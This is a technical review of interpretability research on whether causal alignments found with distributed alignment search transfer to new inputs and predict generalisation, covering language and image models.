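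The scores for the old and new ranges may not have the same baseline. If base and source amounts were drawn at random, a swap that had no effect would agree with the lower-limit algorithm 59% of the time for the old range and 74% for the new one. The new range is lower, so more amounts are above its upper limit, where the answer is no regardless of the swap. An IIA of 0.95 is well above both baselines, but the higher baseline for the new range makes the lack of a drop a slightly weaker result than it seems.

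In the test with new answer words, IIA also fell in the top layers at the last position, and leaving out these locations raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca combines the result of the comparison with the answer word just before it responds. An alignment in those layers could therefore have a high IIA with "yes" and "no" because it moves the answer word itself rather than the result of the comparison. In the earlier layers, the same rotation worked with both pairs of answer words, which is better evidence that it captures the result of the comparison.

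As a control, Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a model with the same architecture as Alpaca but random weights. IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the position, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 66%. IIA dropped to 0% on every transfer test. Wu and colleagues say that these checks "definitively clarify the situation", but the control was easy. In the positions with near-chance IIA, Boundless DAS had found a direction that made "yes" or "no" likely without distinguishing between them, and Wu and colleagues could do the same with "dog" and "give". An accidental alignment that distinguished between the two answers would be harder to expose.

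### New names for trained and untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted non-linear maps to Pythia models on a task in which the model completes a text such as "Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. These maps are a harder case, because they fitted even models with random weights.

In the main experiment, the training and test data for the map shared names but no sentences. Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran a further experiment with otherwise similar sentences, using one set of names to learn the map and an entirely different set to test it. They ran it on the twelfth layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, once with random weights and once after full training.

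With random weights, they could no longer find an alignment that worked, even with a complex, non-linear map. With trained weights, the non-linear map still fitted perfectly, and a linear map had "reasonably high" IIA. The failure on unfamiliar names therefore occurred only in the untrained network, a qualification missing from the paper's discussion.

A plausible explanation is that the map has to supply more of the computation in a random network than in a trained one. After a swap, the network must output a particular name. A random network has no mechanism for copying a name from earlier in the text, so the map has to learn which activations happen to produce each name, such as "Juana" or "Kristi", and this does not help with names it was not trained on. The trained network can already copy names, including those the map was not trained on, so the map only has to change which of the two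 people the network selects.

If this is right, new names are a good test of whether a network can do the task at all. They distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, which ordinary held-out sentences had failed to do. But the experiment does not help a researcher choose between maps for the trained network. The non-linear map did better on new names than the linear one, so choosing by transfer would mean preferring it, although Sutter, Minder and colleagues are more inclined to trust linear maps. A flexible map may transfer well because the trained network does most of the computation, and still move the activations along a route that the network does not normally use.

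Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated their main experiment, with shared names, on five versions of the same Pythia model trained from different random seeds. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but they could not find a good alignment for it even with a non-linear map. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough, since they did little tuning. The search for an alignment can therefore fail even when the network does the task, and such a failure would not be evidence about transfer.

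### New entities and new contexts

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that includes held-out inputs by design. The task is to recall facts about an entity, such as the continent a city is in or the language its people speak. The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Cities are the largest group, with 3,552 entities, six attributes and 150 sentence templates.

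The implied algorithm has a separate variable for each attribute. To test the variable for continent, a researcher runs a language model on the base "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the aligned activations with those from a source such as "Tokyo is a large city". The model should then answer "Asia". With the base "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French".

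Huang and colleagues score these two requirements separately. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes alone. The final score is their average:

score = ½ · (cause + isolation)

The isolation score is needed because a map could pass the cause test by copying everything about Tokyo. For two cities that differ in every attribute, such a map would have a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0, for an average of 0.5. A map that copied nothing would also average 0.5, with the two scores reversed. Only a map that separates the attributes can do much better. Huang and colleagues note that a perfect score may be impossible, since a model need not store every attribute separately. For example, it may not separate a city's country from its continent, because the country determines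 the continent.

The benchmark has two splits, and in both the researcher learns the map on the training part and keeps it fixed for the test. The entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for the final test, with the same sentence templates throughout. This leaves 888 cities that were not used to find the alignment, so a map that memorised cities should fail on this split. The context split divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same, which should expose a map that depends on particular wordings.

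Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 7B. Some, such as sparse autoencoders, find features without using intervention results, and a classifier then selects the features that predict the attribute. DAS learns directly from interventions. Huang and colleagues extended it to multi-task DAS, which trains on both requirements at once by adding a loss penalty for changes to the wrong attributes. Multi-task DAS scored best on the benchmark. The result supports using learned subspaces over single neurons and suggests that training for isolation helps find subspaces that meet both requirements on held-out inputs.

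New cities are a milder change than the new names in the Pythia experiment, where the answers themselves were new. Even if the map was not trained on Tokyo, it has learned to produce "Asia", because that is also the answer for many of the training cities. Each RAVEL split introduces either new cities or new templates, but not both together. Neither split holds back particular pairings of familiar cities and templates, as a compositional split would.

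The isolation score can expose a swap with side effects, which IIA on a single task cannot do. It would not catch every parasite feature. If a map joined a direction that separates cities to one that affects only answers about continents, the answers about language would stay the same and the swap would pass. Huang and colleagues generally restrict the evaluation to questions that the model answers correctly, so the benchmark is not designed to test alignments on inputs where the model fails.

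### From one construction to another

Changing the grammatical construction of a sentence alters more than changing its names or template. In the question "What did the chef cook?", the word "what" is the object of "cook", but it comes at the start and leaves a gap after the verb. Linguists call this relation a filler-gap dependency. It also occurs in topicalisation, as in "That soup, the chef cooked", where the object comes first for emphasis. Linguists have long noted what these constructions have in common, though they disagree about many of the details. If a language model uses one mechanism for both, an alignment found on questions should also work on topicalised sentences.

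Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested this idea in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. They applied DAS to the language model Pythia-6.9B and found evidence of a representation shared by seven types of filler-gap construction. The variable they looked for concerns the link between a filler and its gap, and the test places that link in a new construction. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how language models learn filler-gap dependencies, summarises these results.

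Effects carried over mainly from frequent constructions, such as questions, to rare ones, such as topicalisation. The interventions also had stronger effects when the subjects of the base and source sentences were both animate or both inanimate.

If the model used the same subspace for every construction, and DAS always found it, transfer should be equally good in both directions. The asymmetry has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned a general mechanism from common constructions and added something specific for rare ones, which an alignment learned on the rare ones then picks up. Or the signal in rare constructions may be weaker or noisier, so that DAS finds the shared subspace less accurately. A researcher could try to distinguish these explanations by comparing the learned subspaces, or by learning one alignment on all the constructions together and measuring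 how much worse it does on each construction than an alignment learned on that construction alone.

The effect of animacy supports the same conclusion. Whether the subject is a person or a thing does not affect which word fills the gap, so a fully abstract variable should not depend on it. Either the model's representation of the link is partly tied to the kinds of words involved, or the alignment includes information about animacy that the link does not need. In both cases, "shared" means that the constructions use overlapping mechanisms, not necessarily identical ones.

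### Three cues for a pronoun

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) also kept rotations fixed and tested them on other data, but for a different purpose. The researchers gave language models short texts along these lines: a technician says that they had a bad day, a customer is cheerful because she slept well, and the technician then reports that ___ has finished the repair. The right pronoun is "they", because the text has already used it for the technician. Earlier work on the same dataset found that adding a sentence about a second person makes models much less accurate, while people make almost no errors.

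Trinley and colleagues propose three algorithms, each with its own answer in this example:

- Binding links the technician to the pronoun that the text used for them, and gives "they".
- Recency repeats the latest pronoun, and gives "she".
- Stereotype uses the pronoun commonly associated with the occupation, and gives "he".

They used Boundless DAS to look for each of these algorithms in six models with between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters. At the best layer, IIA ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, so every algorithm had at least a moderate fit in every model. But two algorithms often predict the same pronoun, so a rotation can score well for the wrong one. Trinley and colleagues therefore built three datasets of 14,400 examples. In each dataset, two algorithms agree about the source text and the third differs, which isolates the third.

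They froze the rotation for each algorithm and tested it on all three datasets. In the tests on Alpaca, the researchers hoped that IIA would stay high on the new data. Here, a rotation should do best on the dataset that isolates its own algorithm and worse on the other two. Averaging the scores over the six models gives the following:

| Rotation learned for | Dataset isolating recency | Dataset isolating binding | Dataset isolating stereotype |
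|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Binding | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Stereotype | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The recency rotation performed best of the three on its own dataset in all six models. The binding and stereotype rotations behaved similarly. Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two overlap, and suggest that both retrieve a pronoun attached to the occupation, binding from the text and stereotype from what the model learned in training, while recency copies a word regardless of whom it refers to.

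The evidence for a separate binding mechanism is weak. On the dataset built to isolate binding, the binding rotation did not score highest in any of the six models, and the recency rotation had a higher average score. Scores also vary between models. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on its own dataset and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two, whereas in OLMo-2-13B it scored 0.73, 0.75 and 0.58. The paper is inconsistent about which layers are best for the same algorithms in OLMo-2-7B, which makes some individual figures hard to interpret.

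Trinley and colleagues also report that a mixture of the three algorithms accounts for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. These figures measure how closely the mixture matches the probabilities a model gives to the three pronouns after a swap. They come from swaps of whole activations without a learned rotation, so they don't measure whether the rotations transfer. In several models, leaving binding out of the mixture left the match unchanged or improved it.

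The paper shows that one can separate recency from the other two algorithms in these models, which addresses whether the subspaces are distinct. It does not separately report how well a rotation works on unfamiliar occupations or sentence patterns.

### A carry that the search did not find

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, applied Boundless DAS to addition in two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. One came after the model had learned from worked examples, and the other came at the end of training, after it had also learned from preferences and from rewards for correct answers. The algorithm is ordinary column addition with a carry variable. The model wrote out its steps, and Dalton intervened just before it worked on the column in question.

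In each test pair, one sum carried into the target column and the other did not. Suppose the base is 4132 + 2243 = 6375, with no carry into the tens, and the source is 1517 + 3228 = 4745, where 7 + 8 carries a 1. If the base receives the source's carry, its tens digit should change from 7 to 8 and its answer from 6375 to 6385. Dalton chose pairs in which only one digit should change, and counted a swap as successful only if the whole answer was right. Chance accuracy is therefore close to zero, compared with about 0.5 in many of the experiments with two possible answers.

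Dalton used 1,024 pairs to learn the rotation and 256 others to choose among layers, positions and random seeds. He then froze the result and tested it on 64 new pairs of the same kind.

| Measure | Earlier checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| IIA on the pairs used for choosing | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| IIA on new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| New pairs in which all the other digits stayed the same | 62.5% | 90.3% |
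| Share of dimensions swapped | 52.2% | 51.3% |

Dalton writes that neither intervention "transfers reliably" to the new pairs. The problem seems to start earlier, because the interventions hardly worked even on the pairs used to choose them. With 64 pairs, 1.6% is one success and 12.5% is eight. The final checkpoint did slightly better on the new pairs, though chance could easily explain the difference. The search did not find an alignment, so the experiment could not test whether one transfers.

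The method had little control over the carry even though it swapped about half of the dimensions, whereas a variable in Alpaca needed only 5% to 10%. Two simpler interventions also failed. When Dalton moved the activations along the direction that a probe had used to read the carry, the models shifted towards the predicted answer no more than they did with random directions. When he replaced the activations at the eight positions before the column's calculation, the models did not produce the complete predicted answer in any of the 64 controlled pairs.

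At the end of the prompt, probes read the incoming carry correctly 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value, so the information was at least partly present. Dalton lists several reasons why the interventions might have failed anyway. The models may spread the carry over many positions and layers or represent it non-linearly, or the search may have covered the wrong places. The models might also not add in the way the algorithm describes. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

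A more flexible map might succeed in Olmo, as one did in Sutter, Yao and colleagues' experiment on addition in Llama. Anyone who found one would first have to check, as that team did, whether similar maps can give the carry false values, and then test it on new kinds of sum.

### How far the tests went

The experiments changed different things and measured success in different ways, so their scores do not form a single scale. They can be compared by how much of the original data they left unchanged:

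| Test | New to the alignment | Unchanged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in Olmo | Pairs of sums | Number of digits, type of pair | No working alignment to transfer |
| Limits in Alpaca | The price range | Wording, answer words | IIA about the same |
| Context in Alpaca | Preceding text, positions | Question, answer words | Small drop |
| Answer words in Alpaca | "True" and "False" | Question | Small drop, larger near the output |
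| Names in Pythia | All names, including the answers | Sentence patterns | Failed with random weights, succeeded after training |
| Entities in RAVEL | Cities, people and so on | Templates, many of the answers | Multi-task DAS best overall |
| Contexts in RAVEL | Templates | Entities, answers | Multi-task DAS best overall |
| Filler-gap constructions | The construction | The link between filler and gap | Partial, better from frequent to rare |
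| Pronouns | Which cues agree | Pronouns, type of text | Recency distinct, the other two overlap |

The filler-gap study made the largest change to the inputs and had the most mixed results. This does not establish a general rule, because the study also used a different model and looked for a different kind of variable. None of the tests moved to another task, such as using the alignment for prices to decide whether a temperature lies in a range. The tests also used inputs that were new to the alignment but not necessarily to the model. Pythia's training data presumably included most of the names and constructions, so success on them does not show that the aligned mechanism extends to inputs that are new to the model.

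The pronoun datasets come closest to a compositional split. They use familiar pronouns in familiar kinds of text but combine the cues in new ways, much as "the woman" and "the men" separated gender from number. A researcher could use them to test transfer by learning the recency rotation on examples where recency and stereotype predict the same pronoun, then testing it on examples where they predict different ones and counting how often the model gives the pronoun that recency predicts. A rotation that had mistakenly captured stereotype would fail this test.

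## Whether aligned structure goes with correct answers on new inputs

The transfer experiments tested whether an alignment still works on new inputs, but not whether a network that contains the algorithm's steps also answers more of those inputs correctly. If it does, finding the steps in a network would help predict how the network will generalise. Researchers have looked for this link by comparing networks, training the steps into a network, and using a model's internal variables to predict which of its answers are right.

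### Accuracy and alignment on MQNLI

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Geiger, Cases and colleagues designed a version called Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI) to require composition. A program generates the sentences by filling a fixed template with quantifiers, adjectives, nouns, adverbs and verbs, and sometimes adding a negation. In one pair, the first sentence is "not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea", which means that some sad baker fairly admits every odd idea. It therefore entails the second sentence, that some baker does not admit no idea.

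The vocabulary is easy because each open category has only 100 words, and two different words in the same position are always unrelated in meaning. The difficulty comes from combining the parts. A known algorithm combines them along a tree. It works out how the corresponding words in the two sentences are related, uses the results to relate the corresponding phrases, and continues up to the whole sentences.

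Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks, a pretrained BERT and a randomly initialised bidirectional LSTM, on the hardest split. Its training set is the smallest from which a simple symbolic model could still learn to solve the test perfectly. The table also includes three earlier models.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 88.0% | 54.0% |
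| Ordinary tree-structured network | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| Network built around this task's tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 99.4% | 46.3% |
| BERT | 99.99% | 88.5% |

The LSTM fitted the training data almost as well as BERT but did worse on the test than a model that ignores word order. Geiger, Lu and colleagues suspected that BERT had learned something like the tree, and used interchange interventions to check for it one phrase at a time.

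In an example of such a test, written in the style of the dataset, the base goes from "some baker sells some odd book" to "some baker sells some book", and the source goes from "every professor eats no bread" to "every professor eats no odd bread". The right answer for both is "entails", but the object phrase gets broader in the base, from "odd book" to "book", and narrower in the source, from "bread" to "odd bread". If the base takes over the source's relation between the object phrases, its first sentence has the broader phrase and its second the narrower one. The algorithm then predicts "neither", which the network could not have copied from either input.

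For each phrase and each candidate location, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and ran all one million ordered interchanges. They linked two examples if the interchanges in both directions gave the predicted answer, then looked for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. Within such a set, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network with respect to that phrase. The researchers also required at least one interchange in the set to change the answer, because interchanges at a location with no effect always give the predicted answer when the answer should stay the same.

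For almost every phrase, the largest set contained a significant share of BERT's examples, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller. BERT, the more accurate network, was therefore also the better aligned one. Its larger sets are not simply a consequence of its higher accuracy, because each network was tested only on examples it had answered correctly. For the relation between the object phrases, the best location in BERT was in the fourth layer, at the adjective in the first sentence.

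This single comparison is limited evidence of a general link, though, because the two networks differ in architecture, size and pretraining, and any of these differences could have produced both the accuracy and the alignment. The search also covered more layers in BERT (11) than in the LSTM (at most 6), and it kept the best result. A set needs only one swap that changes the answer, so a large set might consist mostly of swaps that should leave the answer unchanged.

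Both networks learned from pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences, with a label for the relation at each step of the tree. Without the phrase pairs, BERT's test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%, about the level of the bag-of-words model. Measuring alignment in both versions of BERT would give a better comparison, because they differ in accuracy but share the same architecture and pretraining. If the less accurate version were just as well aligned, alignment could not explain the difference in accuracy.

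### Training the structure in

A more direct test of whether structure improves generalisation is to give it to some networks and not to others. In 2022 Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced a method for doing this, called interchange intervention training, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. It uses the same kind of loss as DAS but adjusts the network's weights instead of a rotation. The researcher decides in advance which activations stand for which variable, and the network usually learns from ordinary examples at the same time. When the interchange loss reaches zero, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network on the inputs and swaps covered in training.

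In hierarchical equality, twelve training examples leave sixteen possible functions. If training has forced the network to have the circuit's structure, its later steps receive one yes-or-no value for each pair of items, and each value depends only on its own pair. The examples then determine everything except the value that the second pair gets when both of its items are 1. Two functions remain, the correct one and the one with the "both items are 0" rule, so a random choice would be right half the time instead of one time in sixteen.

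Interchanges of B2 between the twelve familiar inputs cannot rule out the substitute rule, since a network that uses it passes all of them. Swapping the items themselves could rule it out. If the base has A3 = 0 and A4 = 1, and the source has A3 = 1, swapping in the source's A3 creates a second pair of two 1s inside the network. The algorithm gives "the items match" as the right result, so the network learns the missing case from two inputs it had already seen. The researcher's choice of which variables to swap therefore determines whether interchange training improves generalisation by giving the network structure or by supplying answers for held-out combinations.

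Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to MQNLI, to a vision task with handwritten digits, and to ReaSCAN. ReaSCAN is a successor to gSCAN in which a command can identify an object by its relation to others, as in "walk to the red circle that is in the same row as a blue square". Its compositional splits hold out particular combinations of attributes or relations.

The baselines were data augmentation, which adds training examples, and multi-task training, in which the network also learns to predict the values of intermediate variables. The multi-task comparison is more informative because multi-task training, like interchange training, uses the algorithm's intermediate values. But multi-task training, like a probe, only requires the activations to encode those values, whereas interchange training also requires the rest of the network to use them. Interchange training gave the best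 results on all three tasks, and its networks also matched the algorithm more closely.

This is the closest to a controlled experiment on the question, because the researchers changed the structure themselves. It supports the view that having a suitable algorithm inside a network helps with new combinations. It does not show that networks learn such an algorithm through ordinary training, or that other networks generalise well for this reason. The method also requires someone who already knows a correct algorithm. On symbolic tasks, that person could simply run the algorithm, so the method is mainly useful for inputs such as images, where the network has to recognise the parts first.

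A stricter control would train the same network to have the structure of a wrong algorithm, such as one that gives the same answers on the training data but compares the wrong parts. If accuracy on new combinations improved just as much, the benefit would come from the additional training signal rather than the particular algorithm.

### Mixed solutions inside transformers

Other researchers have started from transformers that already generalise and looked for the components responsible. Cheng Tang, Brenden Lake and Mehrdad Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, studied a small transformer that infers the meanings of symbols from a few examples and applies them in new combinations. They identified a circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out a particular computation, and described how it works as a short program. They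 tested this description by disabling components and by editing activations to steer the model's answers in ways the program predicted.

The edits are stronger evidence because disabling a component shows only that the model depends on it, and many different mechanisms may depend on the same component. An edit that produces a specific new answer also tests what the component contributes. But the result comes from one small model whose training suited the task. It shows that a transformer can generalise through an interpretable compositional mechanism, but it doesn't show how often good generalisation has this cause.

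In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Ryoma Kumon and Hitomi Yanaka (2025) searched a trained Transformer for a subnetwork (a part that works when the rest is switched off) that did well on new combinations, and found one that generalised much better than the whole model. Their causal analyses showed that the model depended on syntactic features to reach correct answers, as a compositional account would predict. But the subnetwork also relied on a non-compositional method that the model had acquired early in training.

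The part of the network that generalised best did not have a purely compositional solution, which complicates any simple link between structure and accuracy. In such a network, an alignment with a syntactic algorithm could have a fairly high IIA and still leave out something that produces many of the correct answers.

### Two ways to predict which answers are right

Comparing whole networks gives one data point per network. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead examined individual answers from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found an alignment on familiar inputs and used it to predict which answers to unfamiliar inputs would be correct. If the model relies on the aligned mechanism to answer correctly, signs that the mechanism has broken down on an input should predict a wrong answer.

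Their stronger method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

1. Choose an algorithm that describes how the model solves the task on familiar inputs, and locate its key variable with DAS. Keep the alignment fixed from then on.
2. Run the model on the new input and record the activations aligned with the variable.
3. Put these activations into the model's runs on k familiar inputs that it is known to answer correctly.
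4. Work out what the algorithm predicts for each of these runs, and record how often the model agrees.

When the researcher can extract a definite answer from the output, the score is

score = (number of swaps with the predicted answer) / k

and otherwise it is based on the probabilities that the model gives to the first few words of the predicted answer.

In the task with two names, for example, the variable records whether the answer is the first or second name. Suppose the new text is in another language and the model answers with the first name. The activations from this text should then make the model choose the first name in each of the familiar English texts. If this happens in eight texts out of ten, the score is 0.8. The rest of the activations also influences the answer, so averaging over many familiar texts shows whether the variable has the same effect in all of them.

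The variable's supposed value can come from the new input or from the model's own answer to it. In the first case the researcher knows enough to work out the correct answer directly, so the method is more a test of the theory than a practical tool. In the second case the method needs no correct answers for the new inputs, but it can only detect that the mechanism failed to run, not that it ran normally on a wrong value. For example, when the network that tests the second pair with "both items are 0" receives a new input with two 1s, its B2 wrongly records a mismatch, and its wrong answer also implies a mismatch. Moving B2 into familiar inputs then produces exactly the effect that a mismatch should have, so the wrong answer gets a perfect score.

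The other method, value probing, needs no swaps when it makes a prediction. After locating the variable, the researcher trains a linear classifier on familiar inputs to read the variable's value from the aligned activations. For a new input, the score is the probability of the most likely value:

score = max(p1, p2, …, pm)

If the classifier gives 0.95 to "first" and 0.05 to "second", the score is 0.95. If it gives 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.55, which suggests that the model has not clearly selected either value. Huang and colleagues expected low scores for activations between two classes and outside the region the classes normally occupy. Low scores are less certain outside that region, because a linear classifier often becomes more confident further from the boundary, even where it had no training examples.

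### How well the predictions worked

The tests covered five tasks, two of which, the name-choice task and the price-range task, have well-understood algorithms. The others were RAVEL's factual questions, an instruction-following task called UnlearnHP, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For MMLU, the algorithm described little more than the multiple-choice format.

Huang and colleagues compared their methods with two that do not use causal role. The first, a confidence score, uses the probability the model assigns to its own output. The second, a correctness probe, is a linear classifier that they trained on activations from right and wrong answers, usually at the last position of the prompt. They also applied correctness probes to the aligned activations, which separates the effect of location from that of method.

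Each method ranks answers from most to least likely to be correct. The researchers measured the rankings by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On familiar kinds of input, whether a method used causal features made little consistent difference. Counterfactual simulation had the highest scores on names (0.999) and RAVEL (0.92). But an ordinary correctness probe at the last position scored 0.96 on price ranges and 0.94 on UnlearnHP, compared with 0.91 and 0.92 for the best version of counterfactual simulation. On MMLU, plain confidence scored 0.81, slightly higher than the other methods.

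For the out-of-distribution tests, the researchers changed details that should not affect how to solve the task, such as the wording or the language, and chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives results for six of the ten tests.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Best confidence score | Probe, last position | Probe, aligned activations | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
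|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, other currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Names, other language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, other language | 90%, 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL, other examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, added distraction | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
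| UnlearnHP, rephrased template | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The correctness probe for price ranges fell from nearly perfect to not much better than guessing when the currency changed. Value probing came second with the new currency but did worse than the plain confidence score on names and on both RAVEL tests.

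The two columns of probes give the cleanest evidence about causal role because they apply the same method to different activations. In all six tests on names, price ranges and RAVEL, the probe on aligned activations had a higher AUC than the probe at the last position, by 0.11 on average. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the two probes scored practically the same, as expected if the last position was itself the location of the causal variable, which Huang and colleagues note does happen. When the names task was rephrased, the probe at the last position scored 0.44, worse than guessing, while the probe on aligned activations scored 0.67.

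These results are more direct evidence about whether the model relies on the aligned variable than a high IIA on new inputs is, because they link the variable's state to the model's answers without intervention. The link is still a correlation across inputs, and a confusing input may disturb both the aligned variable and a separate mechanism that produces the answer. The advantage of aligned activations over other locations makes this less likely, but the comparison covers only a few of those locations.

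An alignment can also pass the intervention test but predict poorly. Across locations for a variable, higher IIA generally went with higher AUC, but the relation disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some locations in early layers had a strong causal effect but were weak predictors of whether the answer would be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not it answers correctly, so the errors arise later. They propose that when two alignments have a similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's answers.

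That proposal could help with parasite features, which have no obvious reason to break down on exactly the inputs the model gets wrong. Nobody appears to have tried it on a known one, such as the false carry in Llama.

Counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, unlike a correctness probe, but it multiplies the compute needed to run the model by the number of familiar inputs. It also requires specifying an algorithm in advance. The MMLU results show that a very incomplete algorithm can still be useful, though the gain was small.

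### Circuits compared across styles of image

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Circuit Alignment Score to rank whole image-classification models by how well they will cope with a new style of picture. "Alignment" here means that a network uses similar circuits for the same class of object in different styles, such as photographs and cartoons. The score does not compare the network with an algorithm.

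To extract the circuits, Banerjee and colleagues insert small trainable modules into the last stages of a pretrained network and train them and a final classifier on the source styles. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measure how much the score for a class falls. The units with the largest effects become the nodes of a graph, and the edges represent how much each node influences those in the next stage.

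A graph kernel, a function that compares the structure of two graphs, gives each pair of circuits a similarity between 0 and 1. Let S_ij be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the score is

CAS = (1/c) Σ_i S_ii − 1/(c(c−1)) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij

that is, the average similarity for the same class minus the average for different classes. Suppose there are only dogs and horses. If the same-class similarities are 0.8 and 0.7 and the cross-class ones are 0.3 and 0.2, then CAS = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The score falls if the network treats cartoon dogs very differently from photographed dogs, or if its circuits for dogs and horses become alike.

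The main experiment used PACS, a dataset of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The 48 models combined four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation. For each target style, the researchers trained on the other three, calculated the score from those three, and compared the ranking of the models with their actual accuracy on the target style. The average rank correlation was 0.88. The best of three measures of similarity between activations, called CKA, reached 0.58, and the other two reached 0.23 and 0.14. (The paper describes the calculation of CKA in two incompatible ways, which makes this comparison less certain.)

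Ordinary accuracy on held-out images in the source styles was a stronger competitor than CKA. Its rank correlation on PACS was 0.73, so the circuit score improved on this very simple measure by 0.15, half of its gain over CKA. On two larger datasets, Office-Home and DomainNet, the circuit score reached 0.82 and 0.79, while source accuracy reached 0.68 and 0.62.

When Banerjee and colleagues held the training algorithm fixed, the correlation between score and accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.96. This suggests that the correlation is not only due to differences between training objectives, although models trained to find features common to all styles did have high scores and high accuracy as a group. The circuits were also reasonably stable. On PACS, two circuits extracted from different images in the same style had an average dissimilarity of about 0.10, compared with 0.50 for circuits from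 different styles.

The theory behind the score promises more than the experiments can confirm. For two models whose average scores over all styles differ by m, the probability of ranking them in the wrong order after sampling M styles is at most

σ² / (M·m²)

where σ² is the variance of the difference between their scores from one style to another. If σ equals m, three styles give an upper limit of 1/3 and five give 1/5. The theorem assumes independent random samples from a population of styles, whereas a benchmark contains a handful that somebody chose.

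More importantly, the limit concerns how models rank by circuit score. To extend it to how they rank by accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues have to assume that a model with higher accuracy across styles always has a higher average circuit score. They prove only that, under further conditions, a perfectly accurate model must have preserved and distinct circuits. They support the general assumption with the observed correlations, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 across target styles, so it holds approximately. The correlations would be 1 if the assumption held exactly and three to five styles were enough to estimate the scores.

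The assumption can also fail if a model uses the same circuit in every source style because it depends on the same misleading cue in all of them, as the skin-lesion classifier depended on ink marks. Its circuits would be well preserved and its score would be high until it was tested on a style without the cue. Preserved structure is evidence that a model uses a consistent method, but it doesn't establish that the method is right.

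The abstract presents the score as a prediction from the weights alone, without any data from the target domain. "Weights alone" is misleading, because extracting the circuits takes labelled images in several source styles and a round of training. The claim about target data is correct for the calculation itself, which uses no images in the target style. But the method has settings to choose, and accuracy on the target styles bears on that choice. The most important one is the number of units kept in each layer:

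| Dataset | Units kept | Rank correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 5 | 0.71 |
| PACS | **30** | **0.88** |
| PACS | 164 | 0.83 |
| Office-Home | 30 | 0.78 |
| Office-Home | **60** | **0.82** |
| Office-Home | 200 | 0.75 |
| DomainNet | 20 | 0.65 |
| DomainNet | 40 | 0.70 |
| DomainNet | **164** | **0.79** |

The headline result for each dataset, in bold, is the highest value in its series, and identifying that peak requires knowing the accuracy on the target styles. Applying the best setting from one dataset to the others would give a fairer estimate. With the 30 units that worked best on PACS, the correlation on Office-Home is 0.78, still well above the 0.68 for source accuracy. On DomainNet it would probably be between 0.65 and 0.70, close to the 0.62 for source accuracy, which doesn't require any circuits.
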